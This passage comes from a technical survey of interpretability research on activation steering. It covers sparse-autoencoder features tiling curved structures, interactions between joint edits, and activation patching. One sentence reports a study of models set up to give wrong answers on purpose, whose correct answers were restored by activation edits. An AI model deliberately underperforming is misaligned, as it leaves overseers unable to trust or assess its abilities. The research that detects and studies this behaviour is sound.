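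These results do not show how often such pathways exist in ordinary models, but the evidence from unmodified models mostly favours Wu and colleagues. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples when it could use neither the main direction of variation nor the direction that ordinary DAS had found. None of those 2,232 successes relied heavily on units outside their natural ranges, which fits a genuine signal spread over many directions. In Qwen, the exception noted earlier, the detector flagged 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement. All 49 were at a late layer just before the answer, where the edits had pushed normally active units beyond their usual values. These are only candidates, since there is no ground truth and later layers may compensate when the test restrains earlier ones. The absence of a flag does not rule out a pathway either, because on planted pathways the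 same criterion caught 80 to 94% of the visible cases but at most 2.6% of the in-range ones.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces a given steered activation. With a limited vocabulary and prompt length, there are only finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many activations at a given layer. These are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a random vector to one of them almost surely gives a point that is not among them.

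A difference-of-means vector comes from the model's own activations, so it isn't random. For this case, Mishra and colleagues rely on activations varying so smoothly with the weights that an exact match must hold either for all weights or for a set of weights with probability zero. They then construct weights for which the match fails, so the match has probability zero. The theorem requires at least two prompts on each side of the difference. With only one on each side, adding the vector to one prompt's activation would give exactly the other's. Even if someone chooses a vector to produce a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

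The theorem concerns exact matches in exact arithmetic. Adding a billionth of a steering vector would also produce an unreachable activation, and the same counting argument applies to nearly every point on a curve fitted through averages. The normal edit in the toy circuit is unreachable too. So unreachability doesn't measure how far an edit moved the activation or show whether later layers computed normally.

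In three models with about half a billion to one billion parameters, Mishra and colleagues tried every vocabulary token at each position to find one that reproduced the recorded activation. This search recovered the prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for all the test prompts. The closest token was usually the original one, even at high steering strengths, and the prompts rebuilt from the closest tokens produced unsteered answers. A steered activation can therefore change the model's behaviour while remaining closer to the original prompt's activation than to those of the alternatives.

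That search covered only prompts of the original length. The researchers also put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question. With enough examples, the model began to behave like the steered model, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. A long prefix changes activations for many unrelated reasons, so the distance alone is weak evidence of a different mechanism. But it suggests that prompting and steering can produce similar behaviour with quite different activations.

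Successful steering shows that later layers respond to changes in activations along a direction. To claim that this direction is the feature the model uses, a researcher also needs evidence that ordinary text moves activations along it.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath object to speaking of "the" feature for a different reason. Adding a null direction of the Jacobian to a steering vector gives another vector with the same first-order effect. The Jacobian depends on the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may affect another, but their proof treats the null space as if all prompts shared it. Two vectors are interchangeable on a set of prompts only if their difference lies in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. The earlier counting argument guarantees that such pairs exist for 40 multiple-choice questions, but not for all tokens on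 all prompts.

The experiments don't fill the gap. Besides rating the generated text, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far the next-token scores moved when they added a perpendicular vector of equal length to the steering vector. If steering with and without the perpendicular vector were equivalent, the scores should hardly have moved. They moved 85 to 105% as far as steering alone had moved them in Qwen2.5-3B, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama 3.1 8B. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this change was smaller than the difference between steering with the original vector and steering with a random one. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation 1.41 times as far as adding the perpendicular vector does. If the model responded equally to all directions, the ratio of the change from adding to the change from replacing would therefore be 0.71, and the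 five ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73.

They also compared the difference-of-means vector with the main direction of variation in the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, their cosine was −0.54, yet the ratings of the resulting text differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. A null direction is unlikely to explain this similarity. If the vectors had equal lengths and the response were linear, the part of the second vector perpendicular to the first would need 1.54 times the first vector's effect for the two vectors to have equal effects. A simpler explanation may be that neither edit changed the sentiment ratings much, which comparing the two edits cannot rule out.

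Tan and colleagues provide a clearer case. In models set up to give wrong answers deliberately, they largely restored the correct answers with edits along directions nearly perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction (median absolute cosine 0.05).

The three-coordinate example shows why behaviour alone can't settle which direction is the feature. Starting from (−1, 0, −1), each of these edits raises the score from −1 to 1:

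| Vector added | What it represents |
|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2) | The difference between the class means |
| (0, 0, 2) | The part of that difference that the model reads |
| (0, 1, 0) | The dormant direction |

Recordings of natural activations are enough to rule out (0, 1, 0), because h₂ never varies in them. Choosing between (2, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 2) also requires changing h₁ alone and checking whether any later layer responds.

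## Learned features that share one curved structure

Steering with a single SAE feature assumes that this feature can grow stronger while all the others stay the same. Even though each feature is a fixed direction, this assumption fails if several features cover different parts of one curve. Natural movement along the curve then weakens one feature as it strengthens the next, so an edit that follows the curve has to change both.

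### Eight features on a circle

Suppose that natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and that an SAE has eight features pointing at the circle at intervals of 45°. Two neighbouring features are enough to reproduce any point between them. For a point at an angle θ past the first feature, the strengths are

first = sin(45° − θ) / sin 45°, second = sin θ / sin 45°.

Each feature's strength forms a bump when plotted around the circle. The bump peaks at 1 at the feature's own angle and falls to 0 at its neighbours' angles, so neighbouring bumps overlap. The table compares moving along the circle from 0° with raising only the second feature's strength.

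| Edit | First feature | Second feature | Angle reached | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0° | 1 |
| Halfway along the circle | 0.54 | 0.54 | 22.5° | 1 |
| All the way along the circle | 0 | 1 | 45° | 1 |
| Second raised alone to 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | 15.5° | 1.43 |
| Second raised alone to 1 | 1 | 1 | 22.5° | 1.85 |
| Second raised alone to 3 | 1 | 3 | 34.2° | 3.77 |

Raising the second feature alone takes the activation outside the circle, and its angle never quite reaches 45°, however strong the edit. Even a small step of length e moves the activation 0.71e outwards, because the feature's direction is 45° from the outward normal at the starting point. The outward movement increases when more features cover the circle. With 36 features spaced 10° apart, the same step along the neighbouring feature moves the activation 0.98e outwards.

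The bumps would also appear if natural activations filled the whole disc, which is flat, so they don't prove that there is a circle. The same eight features would reproduce every point in the disc, with each bump scaled by the distance from the centre. In that case, raising one feature would often produce another natural activation. An SAE needs at least three features to cover even a flat plane, because their strengths can't be negative and two features reach only the wedge between them.

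### Counting characters in a line

The most thoroughly studied case of such tiling comes from Anthropic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to predict a newline when the next word won't fit, but its input tokens don't include character counts.

The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each count of characters since the last newline. The 150 averages traced a twisting curve, and six principal components explained 95% of their variance. A relative of the SAE that works across layers learned a dictionary of 10 million features, ten of which covered this curve. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. At most counts, two were active at once, and the ranges widened as the count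 rose. These ten features alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

A linear probe also predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. As with the helix, such a probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the activations that represent it don't lie along a line.

The evidence for a continuous curve is stronger here than for the weekdays. Every count occurs in ordinary text, and a classifier trained to identify the count was typically off by about five characters, so the representations of neighbouring counts overlap. Later parts of the model also use the curve's shape. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with an offset of a few characters, with a similar curve for the line width. The dot product of the count and width vectors is then largest when the line is nearly full. If both quantities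 lay along straight lines, the dot product would keep growing with the count, with no natural threshold.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the six-dimensional space in two ways. Deleting the leading components at one early layer greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a newline, and had little effect otherwise. They also changed the apparent count in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters:

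h′ = h − (average at the true count) + (average at the new count).

They did this at three early layers and for the last two tokens. It changed whether the model broke the line, even when they limited the change to the six dimensions.

This joint edit weakens some of the ten features and strengthens others. The study didn't test an edit to one counting feature alone, so it doesn't show that such an edit would work less well. The circle suggests that raising the feature for 45 to 65 characters at a count of 42 would move the count only part of the way. The effect might also spread to distant counts, because the directions for different counts overlap in a rippling pattern. Their cosine similarity is positive for nearby counts, negative for more distant ones, and positive again for those still further apart. This pattern arises when many distinguishable values have to fit into a few dimensions.

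### How a dictionary can represent a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked whether SAEs generally represent curves in this way. They distinguish three possibilities:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features reproduces the whole curve. The group has one feature for each dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the curve.
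- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own patch, and features for different patches rarely fire together.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping features cover each patch, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

They prove that capture is possible if k features span the curve's k-dimensional space and every pair of features in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, this limit is 1/3, well below the similarity of 0.71 between neighbouring features in the eight-feature example. The proof uses an idealised encoder that allows negative feature strengths. An ordinary SAE does not allow them, so it needs at least k + 1 features to capture a closed curve around the origin.

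The first experiment tested SAEs on artificial activations with a known structure. Each activation was the sum of points from four of 48 shapes, which included circles, spheres, helices and flat discs. The SAEs had 512 features, and the number that could be active at once ranged from 3 to 25. Small groups of features reproduced the individual shapes best when about four were active. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share features, and with many more, the SAE spread each shape over redundant features. Even the best setting can't have fully captured the shapes, since four of them together have about ten dimensions on average.

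Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied nine concepts, among them temperature, age, colour and year. For each concept, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The share of variation explained kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the concept's number of dimensions, which they interpret as dilution.

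Individual features were selective, but not always for a single patch. Some year features followed the decade. Others followed the last digit, so a feature that responded to 1957, 1967 and 1977 covered several separate patches. Weekday features specialised in particular days, but this would also happen if the days formed seven separate clusters.

The experiments support the finding that SAEs spread these concepts over more features than the geometry requires. Bhalla and colleagues propose that this spread explains why steering with single features is often ineffective or brittle, since changing one feature pushes the activation off the manifold. They offer this as an interpretation of earlier negative results and don't test it. Their steering experiment moved activations in short straight segments through the average activations for successive ranges of a concept, such as temperatures from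 cold to hot. The outputs changed smoothly, which shows that steering through these averages affects behaviour. The experiment didn't edit SAE features, so it doesn't show how steering with a single feature would perform.

Explaining brittleness this way also requires showing that tiling is responsible and that leaving the curve does harm. Tiling may not be responsible, because editing one feature can also move an activation off the curve when the features capture it. If two perpendicular features captured the circle and could take negative strengths, raising one of them would move the activation along the tangent at 0° but straight outwards at 90°. Leaving the curve may also be harmless. In the earlier weekday example, where the scores depended only on dot products, an activation outside the circle would only give a more confident answer.

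### Single features and their effects on the output

If single-feature steering is unreliable, the same feature should have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this in Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed features active in several prompts, one at a time, and recorded the change in token scores. They compared each result with the SAE's reconstruction of the activation rather than the original activation, so reconstruction error didn't count as an effect of the feature.

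The study covered two groups of features. Value-like features carry stable information, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a phrase. Features in both groups rarely had effects along one consistent output direction. The effects of value-like features more often had a low-dimensional structure, but they usually spanned several directions. The effects of pointer-like features were mostly diffuse.

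This confirms that an interpretable feature with a real effect can be a poor steering vector, but it isn't evidence that the activations are curved. Removing a feature with direction d and strength z changes the activation by −z·d, which lies along the same straight line in every context, whatever shape the natural activations form. If the later layers had the same Jacobian in every context, the effects would all lie along one output direction too. The effects therefore differ in direction because the later layers respond differently across contexts.

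For pointer-like features, Hoang and colleagues explain such differences by noting that removing a feature that supports copying affects the score of whichever word the model was about to copy, and that word changes from prompt to prompt. The result for value-like features is harder to interpret because the selection was broad. In one SAE, it included 12,900 of about 65,000 features, of which 7,715 were active often enough to analyse. Many of them may be only loosely connected with countries. In addition, the study removed features, whereas steering usually amplifies them, which can push an activation much further from natural ones.

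### Crowded features need less strength

Fine tiling places many feature directions close together. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that crowded features needed weaker edits to steer refusal. One might expect them to need stronger edits, because on the circle, crowding makes each feature less effective at moving the activation to a new angle.

For each feature, they tried eight steering strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the smallest that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points over 100 prompts. They measured crowding by the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. The table gives the rank correlation between this smallest strength and crowding, which is negative when more crowded features tend to need less strength.

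| Model | Layer | Features in the correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 88 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 73 | −0.546 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 300 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 300 | −0.220 |

Using only the nearest neighbour gave a correlation of −0.266 at layer 15 of Llama, the highest value for that model. In Qwen3 8B, crowding helped predict whether a feature could reach the threshold, but not the order of the features that did. The correlation also disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B.

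Even the correlation of −0.546 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in ranks, and the correlation of −0.266 accounts for 7%. Many ranks were tied because 87 of the 88 features in the first row had a cost of 2, 3 or 5. The keyword method for detecting refusals caught only 57.5% of them, which probably weakened the correlations.

Khan and colleagues explain the result by recruitment. Strengthening one feature partly strengthens its neighbours because nearby directions overlap, and the effects add up if the neighbours also promote refusal. This explanation requires only several similar directions that favour the same behaviour, so the features need not lie on a curve.

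The result doesn't rule out a curve either, because increasing refusal may not require moving along one. On the eight-feature circle, aligned neighbours would help an edit that only had to push outwards. But the study doesn't support the idea that tiling makes single features hard to steer with, at least for refusal. It doesn't settle whether crowded features are more brittle, because the researchers left side effects to later work.

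### Overlap and firing together

The angle between two features doesn't show whether they interact on natural inputs. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the effective interference between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × (how often both are active) × (average of zᵢzⱼ when both are active),

where d is a feature's direction and z its strength. Positive interference makes the reconstructed activation longer than the separate contributions would suggest, and negative interference makes it shorter.

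On the circle, if all angles are equally common, neighbouring features are active together an eighth of the time. Their dot product is 0.71 and zᵢzⱼ averages 0.19 while both are active, so their effective interference is 0.017. Interference across all eight neighbouring pairs accounts for 27% of the activation's squared length. Features 135° apart have a dot product of −0.71, but their effective interference is zero because they are never active together.

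A steering edit can activate such a pair together. Raising the feature at 135° to a strength of 1 while the activation is at 0° moves the activation to an angle of 67.5° and a distance of 0.77 from the centre. The two features partly cancel, which never happens on natural inputs, so effective interference measured on ordinary text can miss interactions that steering creates. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that the sign of effective interference alone doesn't show whether an interaction helps or harms later behaviour.

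Khan and colleagues found that whether features fire together added no reliable information about steering cost once they accounted for how rarely the features fire. However, they measured co-firing on only 99 prompts, and many features never fired on any of them. This is too little data to show that co-firing doesn't matter.

The design of the SAE also affects overlap. In SAEs trained on a small Pythia model, Costa and Tolooshams found that stricter architectures reduced overlap specifically among features that fired together, while more flexible ones left some of the constructive overlap in place. Crowding in a dictionary therefore doesn't directly measure the language model's geometry. This may be one reason the steering-cost results differ between models, since the Llama and Qwen experiments used a different type of SAE from the Gemma ones.

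### Explanations that need no curve

Feature splitting is one alternative, since an SAE often divides a single concept into several similar features, each for a slightly different context. Steering with one of them then produces only part of the available effect, even if the concept is a flat direction. Existing methods build a steering vector from the features that score highest on some statistic, such as the difference in average strength between positive and negative examples. To address splitting, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, replaced some of these features with close neighbours of the top ones, weighted by similarity, and kept the total number the same.

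The success rate rose in all 24 combinations of two models, four selection methods and three tasks. The average gain was 1.4 percentage points, and the largest was 4.5. The gains are small, so splitting may cause only part of the difficulty, or the method may recover only part of what is missing.

Features that split a concept and features that tile a curve need different joint edits. Split features push the same way, so raising them together should help. Moving along a curve requires lowering one feature while raising the next. Liu and colleagues found gains from adding similar features, which fits splitting better. But splitting and tiling can occur in the same dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues found three features for counts of roughly 20 to 45 characters. One was active at every line width, one responded more to wide lines and one responded more to positions close to the end of the line.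 Still, the features in dictionaries of three sizes covered very similar ranges of the curve, which suggests that the tiling did not arise by chance in one training run.

A poor SAE dictionary can also produce scattered features and inconsistent effects. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues analysed could leave up to 15% of the variance in activations unexplained, and a single concept may account for less variance than that. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which SAEs with encoders or decoders frozen at random values did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones. If that result holds, successful editing with a feature is weak evidence that the SAE has found a unit the model uses.

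When the evidence for a shared manifold is that features fire together, correlated training data is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. To find groups of features that share a manifold, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to fire together or exclude each other, given all the other features. In their scheme, positive links suggest capture, negative links suggest shattering, and a mixture suggests dilution. The method recovered groups for temperature and colour, and found a new group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

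The Ising model removes associations that arise through other features, but it keeps direct associations that come from the text. Features for a city and its country could have a positive link because writers mention them together, and features for English and Mandarin text could have a negative link because most passages use only one language. Neither link requires a curve, so the researchers also check that each group has a low-dimensional structure. However, a flat plane would pass that check.

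A more direct control varies the concept while keeping the rest of the text the same. Gurnee and colleagues came close to this by removing the line breaks from prose and rewrapping it at 28 widths. The same words then appear at many positions in a line, so the subject matter can't explain why the averages form a curve.

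## Experiments that edit two or more features together

Features that tile a curve have to change together because natural activations lie along that curve. Another possible reason to edit features together is that later layers can respond to two edits in a way that testing each edit alone would not show. To check for this, an experimenter runs the network with no edit, with each edit alone, and with both.

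### The interaction of two edits

Let F(h) be a single number that the network computes from the activation h, such as the difference between two token scores. One edit adds a·u and the other adds b·v. Their interaction is the effect of both, minus the effect of each alone:

I = [F(h + au + bv) − F(h)] − [F(h + au) − F(h)] − [F(h + bv) − F(h)].

If the effects add up, I is zero. For a small edit d, F changes by about g·d + ½dᵀHd, where g is the gradient of F and H is its Hessian. With d = au + bv, the second term becomes

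½a²·uᵀHu + ab·uᵀHv + ½b²·vᵀHv.

Subtracting the two separate effects removes everything except the middle term, so

I ≈ ab·uᵀHv.

The steering Hessian ranked single directions by uᵀHu, which does not measure interactions between them. For example, the function F = x² + y² curves along both axes, yet the effect of editing x and y together is exactly the sum of their separate effects.

The opposite case is F = xy. Starting from x = y = 0, adding only a to x or only b to y leaves F at zero, but doing both changes it by ab. Starting from x = y = 1, the same edits change F by a and b separately, and by a + b + ab together. The interaction is ab in both cases, even though the single edits change F only in the second.

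Whether two edits interact also depends on their directions. If p = (x + y)/√2 and q = (x − y)/√2, the function xy becomes (p² − q²)/2, and edits to p and q don't interact. Near any one activation, the eigenvectors of H give perpendicular directions like these, along which the effects of small edits add. Edits along the same directions may interact at another activation.

Whether two edits interact also depends on how behaviour is measured. Suppose a token's score starts 4 below the alternatives, each edit alone raises it by 3, and both together raise it by 6. The effects on the score add, so the edits don't interact on that measure. But the token's probability rises from 2% to 27% with either edit alone and to 88% with both, which is 36 percentage points higher than if the two separate increases had simply added.

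### Why perpendicular directions can affect each other

The formula contains uᵀHv and not u·v, so perpendicular directions can have a large interaction. They can also affect each other in a simpler way. Suppose the next layer computes

y′ = y + max(0, x).

The x and y directions are perpendicular, but ablating x (setting it to zero) at the activation (2, 1) lowers y′ from 3 to 1. Measuring y at the edited layer would not reveal this change, because y stays at 1 there.

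Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, introduced representational independence, which holds between two directions when intervening on one doesn't change how strongly the other is expressed in later layers. The criterion covers both linear and non-linear effects. They showed that perpendicular directions can fail it and that some directions meet it.

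Representational independence and zero interaction are different properties. In the example, x affects y′, but the effects of editing x and y still add. If the layer instead computed max(0, x + y − 1), raising only one coordinate from 0 to 1 would leave the output at 0, while raising both would produce 1.

### Predicting combinations from individual effects

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the effects of single SAE features predict the effects of combinations. Their procedure for each prompt was:

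1. Find the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token.
2. Keep a random subset of them, each with probability one half, and subtract the contributions of the others. Leave the rest of the activation alone, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.
3. Run the remaining layers and record one number, such as the score of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one.
4. Repeat for 384 subsets.
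5. On 256 of them, fit a model with one coefficient per feature, and another that also has a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs. Test both on the other 128.

The main result is the share of variance that the additive model misses:

residual = average of (response − additive prediction)² / variance of the response.

A residual of zero means that the effects add, but the interaction can be strong even when the residual is small. Suppose there are two features and the response is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The best additive model predicts −0.25 with neither feature, 0.25 with either one and 0.75 with both. It explains two thirds of the variance, leaving a residual of one third, even though neither feature has any effect without the other. The residual is this small because each feature's individual effect is an average over the presence and absence of the other.

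The table gives the median residual over 1,000 prompts, at a layer in the second half of each network.

| Task | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Identifying who receives an object | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
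| Comparing numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

Pairs recovered between 63% and 87% of this residual in most settings, but only 28% for comparing numbers in Gemma. The pairwise model also ranked unseen subsets more accurately than the additive model in all 18 settings, although the additive model's average rank correlation with the true responses was already 0.978. Pairs raised it to 0.996. When Ma and colleagues replaced the pairs with the same number of randomly chosen triples, the predictions got worse in every setting, so the gain doesn't come merely from having more coefficients.

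Interactions were larger at the earliest layer than at the latest in eight of nine comparisons. For factual recall in Mistral, the residual was 26.6% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24. This makes sense if every layer after the edit adds some non-linearity. Weakening the edits by subtracting only half of each contribution also lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as the factor ab in the formula predicts.

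To test whether SAE features are special, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them that span the same subspace and have the same sum. This controls for the average and covariance of the edits, which are the same for random subsets of the mixtures as for random subsets of the original contributions. The SAE features had the lower median residual in all 18 settings, but the size of the gap varied. In Mistral, the median residual was 2.2% for the features and 12.0% for the mixtures on verb agreement, and 6.5% and 6.6% on comparing numbers.

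This advantage may partly reflect uneven feature sizes. If one feature contributed nearly everything, the activation would effectively have two states, with and without that feature, and an additive model would fit any two responses exactly. The mixtures would divide the same contribution into 16 pieces, so any curvature in the response along that direction would count as an interaction between the pieces. The comparison shows that SAE features give a simpler description of these edits, but not necessarily that the network processes them as separate units.

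These experiments all remove features that are already active. Ma and colleagues also tested steering, using 16 SAE features that an existing method had selected for their correlation with correct answers. They added random combinations of these features to Llama 3.1 8B, each at its own layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The pairwise model left 39% of the variance unexplained, compared with 64% for the additive model, and had a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.59.

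So individual effects may predict the results of steering much less well than those of removal. However, the 64% figure is imprecise, since a smaller run with 384 combinations gave 78%. Accuracy also depends on how many answers cross a threshold, so edits can interact in their effect on accuracy even when their effects on the scores add, as in the probability example. In four of the 14 subjects, including law and mathematics, the pairwise model ranked combinations worse than the additive one. It may have been fitting noise, since each subject had only 100 questions.

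### Hidden interactions in activation patching

Even an experiment that patches a single component can involve an interaction. Researchers typically run the network on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, then measure how much one component contributes to the difference between the outputs. They can estimate this by putting the component's corrupted output into the clean run, or by putting its clean output into the corrupted run. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two estimates differ by exactly the interaction between the component and the rest of the network.

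The residual stream makes this hard to avoid, because it carries information from earlier layers past every component. Let m be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and r the change in everything that bypasses it. The interaction is then

I = mᵀH̄r,

where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram formed by the activations in the four runs. For smooth functions this is exact for changes of any size, whereas ab·uᵀHv needs small edits.

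They illustrate the problem with prompts like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Bob". Attention heads move information between tokens, and earlier work had traced this ability to 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. One of these heads helps write the correct name. Restoring its clean output in the corrupted run raises the correct name's score, relative to the other name's, by 2.58, but corrupting its output in the clean run lowers that relative score by only 0.29. The head ranks first by one estimate and twelfth by the other.

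The nine heads that detect the repeated name show the reverse pattern. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run has almost no effect, because the corrupted prompt contains three different names. In the clean run, all nine are among the 26 most important heads. Both estimates are valid, but each measures a head's effect against a particular background.

The size of the problem depends on the prompts. When the corruption changed a single word from singular to plural, the two estimates ranked heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When it used three different names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Interactions were practically absent from 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on such transformers, and these tests may make individual effects look more reliable than they are.

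Patching several components adds an interaction for every group of two or more. For the 26 heads of this circuit, that makes about 67 million possible terms. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured one between whole groups:

| Heads replaced with their corrupted outputs | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

If the effects added, replacing all the heads would lower the margin by 6.19. The interaction is about −2.5. The 118 other heads raise the margin when the circuit is intact. But once the circuit has been replaced, replacing them too raises the margin by 1.08, a reversal that single-head effects would not predict.

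### Why more single-feature measurements don't help

With enough data on single edits, one might hope to infer the interactions. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, proves that this is impossible for a pure pair effect. Write the response to two edits as

response = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + ab·c,

where x₁ and x₂ are the individual effects and c is the pair effect. Every single-feature measurement has a = 0 or b = 0, which multiplies c by zero. A thousand such measurements therefore contain no information about it. One measurement with both edits is enough to find c if x₁ and x₂ are known and there is no noise. Repeating the single edits from another starting activation could also reveal it, but changing the start amounts to making a second edit.

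Testing every pair of features is difficult in practice because there are so many, with 2,016 pairs for 64 features. Erramilli built an artificial response with 64 components and only four non-zero terms, two of them pair terms. It took 64 to 72 measurements of randomly chosen combined edits to recover the pairs and predict new responses. Methods without pair terms explained less than half the variance, even with 256 measurements. With access to the network's gradients, the gradient itself and 12 to 24 Hessian–vector products were enough. Both savings depend on nearly all the terms being zero, and the gradient-based method also benefited from the response being exactly quadratic.

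Erramilli also demonstrates the change from x and y to p and q by describing the activations of the same compiled transformer with two sets of coordinates. The transformer detects the letter A followed by B. With a coordinate for "AB detected", an additive model predicts the detector perfectly. With only the coordinates for "previous letter is A" and "current letter is B", an additive model explains about half the variance, and adding their product explains the rest.

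In GPT-2, he edited groups of attention heads on the same task with Alice and Bob. The primary heads write the correct name, and the negative heads suppress whichever name the model is already copying. Replacing the primary heads' outputs with averages lowered the margin by 0.30, and doing this to the negative heads raised it by 2.27. If these effects added, doing both would raise the margin by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14 because the negative heads have much less to suppress without the primary heads.

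Adding an interaction term for this one pair to an additive model reduced the average error on unseen combinations from 0.386 to 0.259. Adding a term for the better-known interaction between the primary heads and their backups reduced it only to 0.377. The size of an interaction when whole groups are missing therefore poorly predicts how much it matters for other combinations.

Pairs aren't always necessary. For a measure of refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, an additive model explained 98.3% of the variance in unseen combinations after some calibration, and adding pairs produced no detectable improvement. Erramilli recommends starting with the additive model and adding pairs only if it fails on unseen combinations.

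### Interactions inside a layer

Another way to look for interactions is to find features that drive the same neurons. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this for crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that reconstruct the activations of several layers from one set of features. For each neuron in a feed-forward block, it identifies the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input. The interaction of any other feature j with this dominant feature is proportional to

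(size of the neuron's output weights) × |feature j's contribution to the neuron's input|.

The formula comes from an attempt to prove how well a crosscoder explains a model. It gives an upper bound on the error from treating each neuron as if only one feature drove it. The bound can be positive even when the true interaction is zero. For example, if two features contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron that outputs max(0, input), the neuron outputs 3 with both features. This equals the sum of its outputs with each feature alone, so the interaction is zero.

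The measure is easy to use in training. Penalising the smaller contributions in a 33-million-parameter story-writing model raised the dominant feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% without the penalty. So some of the apparent coupling between features comes from how the dictionary was trained. The experiment didn't test whether steering with the less coupled features works better.

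### Joint edits are also longer edits

When a joint edit has a striking effect, the reason may simply be that it is bigger. Adding n perpendicular vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √n, and overlapping vectors give a longer one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, controlled for this in Qwen3-1.7B. Their three SAE features concerned philosophy of mind, the model's disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. The cosines between them were −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the length of their sum is

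√(3 + 2 × (−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) = 1.91.

Subtracting 500 times each direction moves the activation by about 955, so the fair comparison is with single edits of about 1,000, not 500.

At a strength of 500, subtracting any one feature left answers to unrelated prompts, such as a request for a soup recipe, intact. Subtracting all three produced recipes and tyre-changing instructions with placeholders in place of content. A strict detector found this pattern in 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of length 1,000. The combined edit's greater length alone therefore doesn't explain the placeholders. The random edits did remove about a third of the text's lexical diversity.

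Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that the three features can substitute for one another but are jointly necessary for coherent content. If a feature is barely active on a recipe, subtracting a fixed amount removes it and also pushes the activation far in the opposite direction. The edit was also longer than a typical activation during the model's answers, which had a length of about 840. Setting each feature's contribution to zero, as Ma and colleagues did, would test necessity better. A sum of three unrelated SAE features would also be a useful control, because random directions differ from SAE features in more than their meaning.

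### Choosing an edit that disturbs other features less

If changing one feature disturbs others, a steering method can try to compensate. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat this as an optimisation problem. They rescale the activation h and the target direction d to length 1, and look for a new activation x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to |x| = 1 and d·x = α.

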